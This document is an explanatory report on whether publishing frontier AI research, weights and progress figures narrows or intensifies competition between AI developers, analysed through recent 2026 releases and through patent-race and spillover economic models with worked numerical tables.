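# Does publishing frontier research narrow or intensify the race between AI developers?

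## What developers publish, and what it means to narrow or intensify a race

Frontier AI research is work on the most capable current models. A small number of companies do most of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the West and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. These companies compete for customers and staff, but they also publish papers, code, test results and sometimes whole models. Anyone, including competitors, can read or download this material the same day.

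When a leading developer publishes a method, its followers get it for free and catch up at least part of the way. This narrows the race, but it can also intensify it, because a follower that has caught up has a better chance of winning and so more reason to spend, while the leader has a closer rival and less time to spare. Publication can also make developers hurry less, because a discovery that others can soon use earns its discoverer less.

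In one week in October 2026, the gap between American and Chinese open models narrowed while developers rushed to release. Meta released Muse Spark Open for anyone to download, and Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the distance between the best American and the best Chinese open models fell by roughly half. Two smaller developers, Reflection and Mistral, had already announced scores for their own models, but Meta released its model before either of them released theirs. The gap narrowed because Meta published a better model, not because it had learned from another developer's publication, as far as outsiders can tell. The two outcomes occurred together, but the episode doesn't show that openness caused either.

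### What a rival gets

Method disclosure is the publication of knowledge that a rival can use to build its own models, such as ideas, training recipes and code. A training recipe covers which data to use, in what order and with which settings, as well as which attempts failed. A rival that has the recipe can skip the failed experiments and reuse the method for its next model, but it still needs the chips, the data and some months of work. Code shortens that work because it contains the small decisions that papers leave out.

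Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a model is open-weight when anyone can download and run them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which others need to replicate the model. Few developers release all of these. Meta released its Llama models with the code for running them but not the code for training them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

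Releasing a model's weights therefore gives others a finished model but not the means to develop one. When Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days and it stopped taking subscriptions. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot's plan to release the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model on their own machines. Nobody can take weights back after their release, and a rival that downloads them can sell the model, adapt it, or use its outputs to train another model (distillation). However, the rival does not learn how to make the model's successor from the download.

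How much a release adds depends on how soon the recipient would have had something as good anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that an actor finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, and so waits 1/λ years on average. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt), so if the model is worth *q* to the actor, release adds *q*e^(−λt) to its expected capability at that date. With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, release adds 39% of the model's worth to the attackers after one year and 50% to the defenders. Commey is writing about security and treats the model as already built, but the same arithmetic applies to a rich follower and a poor one. The poor one gains more, so the gap between them narrows, and the total capability in circulation rises.

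A developer can also reveal how far along it is without revealing how it got there, which is called progress disclosure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that companies normally keep secret, the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. Pachocki conceded that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

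In practice, publishing progress can also reveal method. OpenAI's curve is nearly flat for years and then bends sharply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read it as evidence that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the later stages of training, and that pretraining has since begun to improve again. A competitor who reads the curve the same way learns which stages of training to examine. Anthropic seems to take this danger seriously. It gave the evaluation group METR access to internal data on how much AI speeds up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

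The remaining kind of publication is safety findings, which are ways to test a model, monitor it, or keep it under control. They do little for a rival's position in the race and may make its models less dangerous. How much they help seems to depend on whether anyone has time to use them. In the simulations of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that adopts half of the leader's safety progress lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 99% to 94% if both race at full speed, and from 94% to 47% if the leader pauses for twelve months to do safety research. The contrast between a drop of five points and one of 47 is more interesting than the levels themselves, which deserve little trust because another version of the model puts the risk without any adoption at 80% for the race and 29% for the pause.

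Placing all these releases on one scale is useful for some purposes, but it hides too much for a question about races. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives each release a number from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public, no restrictions). OpenAI's loss curve would score close to 0 on a scale of access to models, yet rivals learned from it something they badly wanted to know.

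### Four outcomes to keep apart

A race narrows when the gap between the leader and a follower shrinks, but whether it has shrunk can depend on whether the gap is measured in time or capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since closed models first reached an open model's current score, and put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Mozilla's report, citing the research group Epoch AI, gives an average gap of eight points on a capability index, or about four months. If every developer started to progress twice as fast, that gap would fall to two months but remain eight points.

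The race intensifies when developers put more money, computing power and staff time into making their models more capable. Outsiders see little of this research effort. A company's total spending is a poor measure of it on its own, because the total also covers serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power, which would help.

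The overall pace of progress differs from the amount of effort, because effort can be wasted and good ideas can make it go further. The measured pace also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that progress on OpenAI's loss figures sped up in February 2026 to about seven times the earlier rate. Loss leaves out the later stages of training, where much of the earlier progress took place.

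The last factor is the leader's freedom to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Whether a leader can risk slowing down alone depends on how long it could do so before a rival passed it, and on what it would lose then. A wide lead makes slowing down easier, and so would an agreement under which the rival slows down too.

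Publishing can narrow the gap between labs and either intensify the race or ease it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Lab A has taken ten research steps and Lab B four. Either can gain a tenth of a step per month by spending ten million dollars a month. A feels safe and B has little hope of catching up, so neither pushes hard. If A publishes an old recipe that lifts B to step eight but keeps its newer work secret, whichever lab then gets ahead keeps the customers, so both spend more. If both labs instead publish everything as they find it, B trails by only one step, the time it takes to copy. Both then spend less, because a discovery gives its owner an advantage for a few weeks at most.

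| | Gap, in steps | A's monthly spending | B's monthly spending | Total | If A stops, B draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any publication | 6 | $30m | $10m | $40m | 60 months |
| A publishes one old recipe | 2 | $50m | $40m | $90m | 5 months |
| Both publish everything | 1 | $20m | $5m | $25m | about 1 month, by copying |

The gap shrinks either way, while total effort more than doubles under the single publication and falls by more than a third under full sharing. Pace follows neither of them exactly. At the start B was spending its ten million on rediscovering what A already knew, so only A's thirty million moved the frontier. Under full sharing nearly all of the remaining twenty-five can, provided the labs do not work on the same problems, and the frontier slows by only a sixth. The last column needs care as well. With everything public, A loses its lead within a month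 of stopping, but it loses little by that, since it can copy whatever B finds in the meantime. (B, of course, has not stopped.)

### The economics behind the example

The arithmetic doesn't force the labs to behave this way. The spending figures represent motives that economists have studied in other industries, and the economists' terms for them recur in this report.

Two drug companies working on the same medicine are in a patent race. The first to file gets the patent, and the other gets very little for years of research. AI developers rarely compete for patents, but the patent-race model fits any contest in which being first brings most of the reward.

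A carmaker that takes apart a competitor's new car to see how the body fits together benefits from a knowledge spillover, which means it uses findings that another firm paid for. A finding's appropriability is how much of its value stays with the firm that made it. Secrecy and patents raise appropriability, but a firm can sometimes profit from an idea that everyone is free to copy. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that works out how to reach difficult ore and still earns something from the ore in its own ground after others learn the method. An AI developer with plenty of computing power may profit from its published findings in the same way. Moonshot, which ran short of computing power, had more reason to let others host its models.

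Some firms benefit more from spillovers than others. A steelmaker with its own metallurgists can read a paper on a new alloy and try the alloy within weeks, while one that closed its laboratory years ago may not see that the paper matters. Economists call the ability to recognize and use outside research absorptive capacity, and firms build it by doing research themselves. A follower therefore has a reason to keep spending on research even when the leader publishes a great deal.

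Business stealing explains why a race can be wasteful. Suppose a phone maker spends heavily to release a new camera one month before its competitor. It may win millions of customers. Those customers gain a month with a better camera, and any profit the maker earns beyond the value of that month comes at its competitor's expense. When much of the reward for being first comes at competitors' expense, firms will spend more on being first than it is worth to anyone else.

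### One lab's choice and everybody's rule

In the table, A's single publication is one company's decision, and full sharing is a rule that binds both. This difference matters at least as much as what gets published. A lab that publishes its methods when others don't have to gives up some of its advantage and leaves its rivals free to keep their next discoveries secret, so there is still a reward for getting ahead. A rule, law or strong custom that makes everyone publish reduces what any developer can expect to earn from a discovery. Bostrom draws the same distinction and finds that one lab's openness plausibly speeds up progress, while the effect of a general rule could go either way.

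Rules also change what developers choose to release, and not always as intended. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, a regulator sets a threshold of openness and penalises developers below it. The developer then chooses between staying off the market, opening everything, opening as much as it would have for commercial reasons, and opening just enough to meet the threshold. Some developers will open exactly as much as the exemption requires.

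A developer can also publish its own figures and invite others to do the same, which falls between acting alone and following a shared rule. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures together with a proposal for shared transparency standards and common limits on training. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describing this as "responding in kind". Two companies publishing their curves does not yet establish a norm, and the curves are hard to compare. Before Anthropic published its curve, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces per word, which makes each piece easier to predict. A naive comparison would therefore make the models appear closer to any fixed limit than they are.

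### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish which assumptions lead to more effort and which to less, as in the two-lab example, but not how large the effects are or which assumptions fit AI. Experiments can address both questions, because the researcher can change what players learn about each other, hold the rest fixed, and watch what they do, though the players usually compete for small sums over about an hour. Records from other industries cover real firms with real money at stake, and a change in patent law sometimes comes close to an experiment. But a drug or a disk drive takes far longer to copy than a file of model weights.

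Data on AI developers are directly relevant but hard to interpret, because there are few developers, their effort is mostly hidden, and their habits keep changing. For example, several leading developers have recently become more secretive. In early October 2026, several Western firms released open models within a week. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) described this as a race. The firms may have been responding to one another or may have finished at about the same time, and the release dates alone are not enough to tell which.

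## Patent-race models: how the gap between rivals changes their effort

The two-lab example used invented spending figures. In a patent-race model, the economist instead works out what each firm would spend if it cared only about its own expected profit and assumed its rivals reasoned the same way. The solution is an equilibrium, where no firm could do better by changing only its own spending. Economists have built such models since the 1970s, and their results differ on what happens when a follower catches up. In most of them, both firms then work harder, but under some assumptions the follower reduces its effort once the gap is smaller.

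### Races in which nobody can be ahead

In the simplest race, firms decide how much to spend, and chance then determines when each one succeeds. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) gives each firm a discovery rate *h*, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if nobody has made it yet. The firms' rates add up, so if two firms would each take two years on average alone, the first discovery comes after one year on average. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize *W*.

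Loury's firms pay for their research once, at the start. If a firm spends *x*, its rivals' rates add up to *a*, and future money loses value at rate *r*, its expected profit is

W·h(x) / (a + r + h(x)) − x

The firm raises *x* until one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected prize. In equilibrium all *n* identical firms do this at once, so that *a* = (*n* − 1)*h*(*x*) and

W·h′(x)·(a + r) / (a + r + h(x))² = 1

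As more rivals join, each firm invests less because it cannot recover its money if another firm wins. The discovery still comes sooner, since the newcomers add more than the others cut. For example, suppose the prize is 1, the discount rate is 0.1, and a firm pays a one-off cost of *h*²/2 for a discovery rate of *h*. Adding a third firm to a race between two lowers each firm's discovery rate from 0.50 to 0.46 but raises the total from about 1.0 to 1.4.

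Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the timing of the costs. Their firms pay as they go and stop paying when anyone makes the discovery. Winning brings a firm the prize, *W*, but ends the race, and still being in the race is worth *V*, so the firm gains *W* − *V*. Each firm raises its discovery rate until the cost of a slightly higher rate equals that gain. More rivals lower *V*, which increases the gain from winning, so each firm works harder. With the same prize and discount rate, and a cost of *h*²/2 per year for a discovery rate of *h*, a single firm chooses a rate of 0.36, while each firm chooses 0.70 when there are two and 0.81 when there are three.

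AI developers have both kinds of cost. They cannot recover money spent on a data centre, but they stop paying for salaries and rented computing power when a project ends. In both models, total effort rises with the number of rivals, and business stealing leads each firm to spend more than it would if the firms set their spending jointly. Both models therefore predict more total research if a publication lets another developer enter the race.

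Memoryless patent-race models cannot show what happens when a lead shrinks, because no firm in them can have a lead. A firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, so after five years of work it is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than a firm that started this morning with the same budget. Publishing everything a firm had learned would change nothing in these models, because past work does not improve even that firm's own chances.

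### How a small lead can end a race

The first example in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) is a race in which a firm's discovery rate rises with the time it has already spent on research. Each firm either spends a fixed amount per year or leaves permanently. The prize is large enough to make staying for the whole race worthwhile for one firm, but not for two.

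Suppose firm A starts one day before firm B. Both lose money at first and hope to recover it as their discovery rates climb. A is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival that never quits. After that, B can't drive A out and would lose money by staying. B can foresee this on the first day, so it never enters. This is called ε-preemption (ε stands for an arbitrarily small number) because any head start is enough. B stays out even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as A's.

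The argument fails if B can leapfrog, meaning overtake A in accumulated progress. When the research has stages, luck may let B complete the first stage before A, and A may then be the one to leave. Delayed information also makes leapfrogging possible. In another of their examples, there is no luck, but each firm sees its rival's progress only at the end of a period. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Two firms that are level and close to the finish both take two steps. If B is one step behind, it randomises between quitting and taking two steps, while A randomises between taking one step and two. If B is two or more steps behind, it quits and A slows to one step per period.

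If A publishes enough near the finish to bring B from two steps behind to level, their combined research rises from one step per period to four, two by each firm, and its cost more than quadruples. The frontier moves only twice as fast because half of the work is duplicated. If publishing instead brings B from ten steps behind to five, neither firm changes pace.

Gilbert's (2006) survey of this literature, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares a secure leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which only has to block the wind of the boats behind it. Similarly, Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. AI developers do not currently behave this way. Moonshot's models trail the best closed models by months, yet the company keeps releasing new ones. Either followers believe they can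 overtake the leader, or second place is more profitable than it is in these models.

### When the follower stays in

If discovery is uncertain and the follower still has reason to continue, the gap between the firms changes how hard each one works. In the main model of Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap shrinks.

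Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached similar results by adding an intermediate step to Lee and Wilde's race. A firm must make two breakthroughs to win, the first of which is worth nothing by itself, and each firm can see whether its rival has made it. They proved that, whenever each increase in speed costs more than the last, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and both speed up if the follower catches up. How the firms respond when one first pulls ahead depends on the model's parameters. In most of their simulations the new leader sped up, but the firm that had fallen behind never did.

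An example with two developers, A and B, shows where these results come from. The prize is worth 1 and the discount rate is 0.1 per year. A developer pays *x*²/2 per year for a chance *x* per year of making its next breakthrough, so doubling its effort quadruples its cost. A has made its first breakthrough and B has not.

The calculation starts from the end of the race. Suppose that both have one step left, and let *V* be the value of the race to each of them. For a developer with effort *x* whose rival has effort *y*,

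0.1V = x(1 − V) − yV − x²/2

The left side is the return that an asset worth *V* should earn in a year. On the right are the chance of winning times the gain, minus the chance of losing times the loss, minus the cost of research. The developer's best effort is *x* = 1 − *V*, where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. The rival is in the same position, so *y* = *x*, and putting both into the equation gives

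1.5x² − 0.9x − 0.1 = 0

The positive solution is *x* = 0.696, which makes *V* = 0.304.

Now take the uneven race. A has effort *x* and value *L*, and B has effort *y* and value *F*. A breakthrough by B does not win the prize. It brings B level, after which each developer holds the 0.304 just calculated. Therefore

0.1L = x(1 − L) − y(L − 0.304) − x²/2, with x = 1 − L

0.1F = y(0.304 − F) − xF − y²/2, with y = 0.304 − F

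Solving these together gives efforts of 0.469 for A and 0.249 for B, and values of 0.531 for A and 0.055 for B. If A publishes its first breakthrough, B also has one step left, and both exert an effort of 0.696.

| State of the race | A's effort | B's effort | Total effort | Total spending per year | Value to A | Value to B | Average years until someone wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have two steps left | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 3.1 |
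| A has one step left, B has two | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| A publishes, so both have one left | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| A patents its first step and B must stop | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0 | 2.8 |

Publication closes the gap between A and B, nearly doubles total effort and more than triples spending. A's chance of winning falls from 83% to 50%. A works harder after publishing because winning from a tie adds 0.70 to the value of its position. Winning from ahead would have added only 0.47, since that position was already worth 0.53. B works harder because its next breakthrough now wins the prize instead of bringing it level with A.

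Some of this effect comes from how close the prize is. In a race with a third step, if A publishes when it has two steps left and B has three, A's effort rises only from 0.32 to 0.35, while B's rises from 0.15 to 0.35. Total effort rises by about half. Publishing early in a race still intensifies it, but by less, and mainly by raising the follower's effort.

### Selling the breakthrough instead

If A publishes its intermediate result, A loses 0.227 and B gains 0.249. Grossman and Shapiro studied what happens if A instead licenses the result to B for a fee. Both can benefit whenever two level firms are worth more in total than a leader and a follower. Here the totals are 0.608 and 0.586, so any fee between 0.227 and 0.249 leaves both better off. The total is higher for level firms because B no longer has to rediscover what A knows, and because two laboratories with rising costs can reach a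 given speed at lower cost than one.

Licensing intensifies the race as much as free publication does, which can make licensing unprofitable. If the prize in the example is worth 10 instead of 1, sharing the first step again roughly doubles total effort and lowers the developers' combined value from 6.88 to 6.60, so no fee would satisfy both. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, licensing was also less attractive when the prize was large, and more attractive when firms were impatient or extra speed was expensive. AI developers seem to expect a very large prize, so a leader is less likely to sell its best methods to a direct rival. In this model, a leader has even less reason to give them away, so a developer that publishes must be getting something the model leaves out.

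Patenting the first step has the opposite effect to publishing it. In the example, the patent removes B and halves total effort. But developers who know the rule in advance also adjust their effort on the first step. Each puts in an effort of 0.46 if they expect the breakthrough to bring a patent, 0.35 if there is no rule, and 0.11 if they expect to have to publish. Spillover models study how sharing research lowers the return on it.

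### When the follower outspends the leader

In 1998 the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome before the public Human Genome Project, which had started years earlier. Celera did not give up despite being behind, and the public project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) used this case to argue that models in which followers reduce their effort are incomplete.

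In Doraszelski's model a firm's discovery rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ

where *u* is its current effort and *z* is the knowledge it has built up, part of which it forgets each year. The constants λ and γ set how much present and past work contribute. If γ is zero, the race is memoryless. If γ is positive, a firm with a large stock of knowledge may make the discovery even in a year when it does little, so it can afford to spend less. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. The follower has less to fall back on and spends more.

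Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with ψ = 1, so that each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the discovery rate, and half with ψ = 2, so that each unit adds more than the last. With ψ = 1 the follower always outspent the leader and the gap shrank without any publication. For a given total of knowledge, the firms together also spent most when their stocks were unequal, which is the reverse of Grossman and Shapiro's result. With ψ = 2 the leader had a strong reason to keep building. The follower outspent it at every gap in only 13% of the combinations, and spending peaked when the firms were level in 74% of them. (These are shares of the settings Doraszelski chose to try, not of industries.)

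Doraszelski did not model publication, but the results suggest that when ψ = 1 it would narrow the gap between rivals and ease the race. A follower that receives knowledge cuts its own spending. The leader responds by spending more if its own stock of knowledge is large and less if it is small. In the simulations, a firm's own knowledge influenced its spending more than its rival's knowledge did, so total effort would probably fall.

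The result depends on adding past and present work together. This implies that a firm with enough knowledge would eventually win without doing anything further, which is hard to believe of most research. Doraszelski notes that if knowledge and current effort multiplied each other, so that knowledge was useless without effort, the leader would have more reason to work and the pattern would shift back towards dominance by the leader. AI research looks closer to this second case. A training recipe leads to no discoveries until somebody pays for another training run, and a better recipe makes each run more valuable. Experiments already under way fit Doraszelski's additive formula, since their results arrive later at little further cost, but a developer that publishes a method does not give rivals those experiments.

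The models in which catching up makes both sides work harder therefore seem the better guide to AI, provided that the follower gets close enough to win and that winning is worth much more than coming second. The second condition may be less likely to hold. When Doraszelski raised the loser's payoff towards the winner's, both firms cut their effort, and in the extreme case each preferred to wait for the other to make the discovery.

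### A frontier with no finish line

A patent race ends when somebody wins, but AI developers sell one model while they train the next, and a developer that falls behind this year can lead next year. If a developer believes that the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead for good, it faces something close to a patent race. Otherwise there is no final prize, so developers don't put in the extra effort that comes from being near one.

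A single publication also matters less because the gap can open again. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this with a simple formula in which the leader advances at speed *v*, the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and the follower closes a share *d* of the gap *G* each year by learning from the leader. The gap then changes at the rate *v* − *a* − *dG* and moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*d*. If the leader takes two steps a year, the follower takes one, and *d* is 0.5, the gap settles at two steps. If a publication cuts the gap to one step, half of that reduction is gone after about 17 months. A lasting change in openness that doubles *d* keeps the gap at one step for as long as both speeds stay the same. Because the formula treats those speeds as fixed, it can describe how openness narrows a race but not whether the developers respond by working harder.

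*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose how fast to advance along an endless frontier. Each firm earns continuous profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Development costs nothing, and the only reason to hold back is the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. This disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed whatever the gap between them, so a publication that closed the gap would not change their effort.

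At higher risk, there is an equilibrium in which effort does depend on the gap. The follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause if capability is only slightly ahead of safety, and both race if it is too far ahead for waiting to be worthwhile. A publication that brought the follower level could therefore stop the follower from racing if capability is only slightly ahead, or end the leader's pause if it is too far ahead.

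## Spillover models: how openness changes the return on research

In the patent-race example, developers put less effort into their first breakthrough if they expected to have to publish it, because sharing would lower the return on their research. Economists also study this effect with spillover models, in which firms improve their products gradually instead of racing for a single prize, and part of every improvement reaches their rivals.

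### Why free findings discourage research

Information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) shows that once a finding exists, the best price for society is zero, because another person can use it at no extra cost and benefit. But at that price, a firm earns nothing from its discovery and has no commercial reason to look for the next one. A firm that keeps the finding to itself earns something, but too few people use it.

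Selling the finding is also difficult, because a buyer can't tell what a secret method is worth without seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. That would make the licensing deals described earlier hard to strike. Secrets also leak, because products reveal something of how they work and staff change employers. Arrow expected private firms to do too little research, especially basic research, because its value lies in later discoveries that are hard to foresee or charge for. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, includes an optional correction for the same problem. It lowers the modelled productivity of AI research to account for firms ignoring what their findings are worth to others.

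Michael Spence added a second effect in 1984. Spillovers weaken each firm's incentive to do research, but they also make each unit of research more useful, because several firms benefit from work that only one has to do. According to *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007), Spence saw joint research ventures as a way to restore the incentive.

### Less research, more progress

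d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, put both effects into a model of two identical firms. Each firm first decides how much research to do, and then how much to produce. If firm *i* does *x*ᵢ units of research and its rival does *x*ⱼ, making one unit of the product costs firm *i*

A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

Here *A* is the cost before any research, and β is the spillover share, which runs from 0 (the rival gains nothing) to 1 (the rival gains as much as the firm that did the research). Doing *x* units of research costs γ*x*²/2. The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the firms' total output. In this model, making a product worth a dollar more to customers has the same effect as making it a dollar cheaper to produce, so *x* can also stand for improvements in an AI model's capability.

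Both firms can work out in advance how research will affect their sales. Firm *i* will sell

[(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The 2 in (2 − β) comes from the firm's own lower cost, and the β is what it gives back because its rival's cost falls as well. Each firm raises its research until one more unit costs as much as it adds to profit. This happens at

x* = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

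Suppose that *a* − *A*, which measures the size of the market, is 10, that *b* is 1 and that γ is 2. (Strictly, the model covers only values of β between 0 and 1, so the first and last rows are limits.)

| Spillover share β | Each firm's research | Each firm's research spending | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 8.16 | 2.86 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 4.94 | 3.33 | 14.8 |
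| 1 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 2.86 | 16.3 |

When half of every finding leaks, each firm does 22% less research than under secrecy and spends 40% less on it, yet its production costs fall by 17% more. With full sharing, production costs fall by as much as under secrecy, for a quarter of the research spending. The cost reduction is largest when β, the share of each finding that leaks, is one half. This holds for any market size, because β affects the reduction only through the product (2 − β)(1 + β). A drop in research budgets after an industry becomes more open is therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed.

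The firms earn most when both share everything, but neither would share alone. If one firm shares all its findings while the other keeps its own secret, the firm that shares earns 4.1 and the other earns 23.0. A rule that binds both firms can therefore make them better off, even though each would break it if it could.

The table probably overstates the benefit of openness, because the model assumes that the two firms never make the same discovery. Since research costs rise steeply within each firm, two laboratories that pool their results can also do a given amount of research for half of what it would cost one laboratory. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) reports an objection by Amir that a firm in this model may do better by giving a research dollar to its competitor than by spending it on its own research. Grünfeld considers this harmless when the firms are identical. But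 AI developers often work on the same problems, so pooling their findings would add less than the model assumes.

Developers don't fully control how much of their research spills over to rivals. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expected general, early-stage research to leak more than specific development work, and findings to spread more easily when products are standardised than when they are differentiated.

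If the two firms set their research jointly but still compete for customers, each chooses a research level of (1 + β)(*a* − *A*) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]. With no spillovers, joint planning lowers each firm's research from 2.86 to 1.25, since neither firm gains by taking the other's sales. With full sharing, joint planning raises research from 1.43 to 4.00, because each firm counts the benefit to the other. Developers who shared all their methods and planned their research together would have a commercial reason to speed up, so an agreement on pacing would need to limit capability directly.

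### When one firm starts ahead

Identical firms have no gap to close, but the same equations also apply to a leader that starts with a unit cost of 9 and a follower that starts at 11, with *a* set to 20 and everything else unchanged.

| Who shares | Leader's research | Follower's research | Total research | Leader's final cost advantage | Fall in the lowest cost on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
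| Nobody | 4.86 | 0.86 | 5.71 | 6.0 | 4.86 |
| Both share half | 2.89 | 1.56 | 4.44 | 2.7 | 3.67 |
| Both share everything | 1.76 | 1.10 | 2.86 | 2.0 | 2.86 |
| Only the leader shares everything | 1.21 | 3.29 | 4.50 | −1.3 | 2.50 |

Under secrecy the leader's advantage triples, because a firm that sells more gains more from each cut in its costs. Sharing prevents this but slows the frontier, even at the half-way share that produced the most progress for identical firms. At that share, the follower gains more progress than the leader loses, but the follower's gains do not advance the frontier. If only the leader shares, it cuts its research by three quarters, while the follower does nearly four times as much and overtakes it.

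Total research falls by a fifth in that last case, whereas publication nearly doubled it in the patent-race example. One reason is that being first brings no extra reward here, so drawing level does not give both firms a sudden reason to do more research. The other is that the leader knows before it starts that it will have to share, so it does less. An unexpected release of old findings would not have this second effect, because the work behind them is already done. A surprise release is therefore more likely to intensify a race than a policy that everyone expects.

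### Research as the cost of learning

In these models a firm receives its rival's findings without doing anything. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, instead made learning depend on the firm's absorptive capacity, and showed that spillovers may then raise an industry's research spending.

Suppose rivals do *X* units of research, a share β gets out, and a firm that does *x* units of its own can use a fraction *s*(*x*) of what gets out. Its usable knowledge is

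x + β·s(x)·X

One more unit of research adds one unit of knowledge directly and β·*s*′(*x*)·*X* units through better learning, where *s*′ is the rise in the usable fraction. Part of the new finding also reaches a rival, which can use a fraction *s*ᵣ of what gets out. Let *v* be the value to the firm of a unit of its own knowledge and *w* its loss when the rival gains a unit. Leaving aside that *v* may fall as knowledge becomes plentiful, more spillover gives the firm a stronger incentive to do research if

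v·s′(x)·X > w·sᵣ

For example, if rivals do ten units of research and one more unit of the firm's own research lets it use an extra 3% of what gets out, the firm learns up to 0.3 units more. If a rival can use half of what gets out from the firm's extra unit, it gains up to 0.5. Spillovers then encourage research as long as each unit a rival gains hurts the firm less than 60% as much as each unit the firm learns helps it. This condition is easiest to meet when rivals' advances do the firm little harm and when learning is hard, so that the firm's own research greatly increases what it can use.

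In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) described a test of the theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers. They used managers' ratings of how well firms in their industry could protect innovations, taking better protection to mean smaller spillovers. Better protection was associated with a larger increase in research spending in industries that relied mainly on applied science, where they assumed learning was easier, and in industries with few competitors. This supports the theory, but it mostly shows that leaks discourage research less in some industries than in others. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, because its relevance to an industry was associated with about as much extra research as the relevance of some basic sciences. They suggested that people in a fast-moving field need more research to keep up, an explanation that applies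 at least as well to AI today.

Other economists have found the effect weaker than it first appears. Grünfeld added absorptive capacity to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model and found that it raised research only if the market was small or the learning effect was weak. When a firm learns from its rivals' research, the rivals have a reason to do less of it, which leaves the firm less to learn. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, note that new outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to catch up for countries far behind the frontier. Leaders may have little to learn from their rivals. *R&D/Returns Causality* raises the puzzle of what a firm that does half of an industry's research could learn from rivals that each do 5%.

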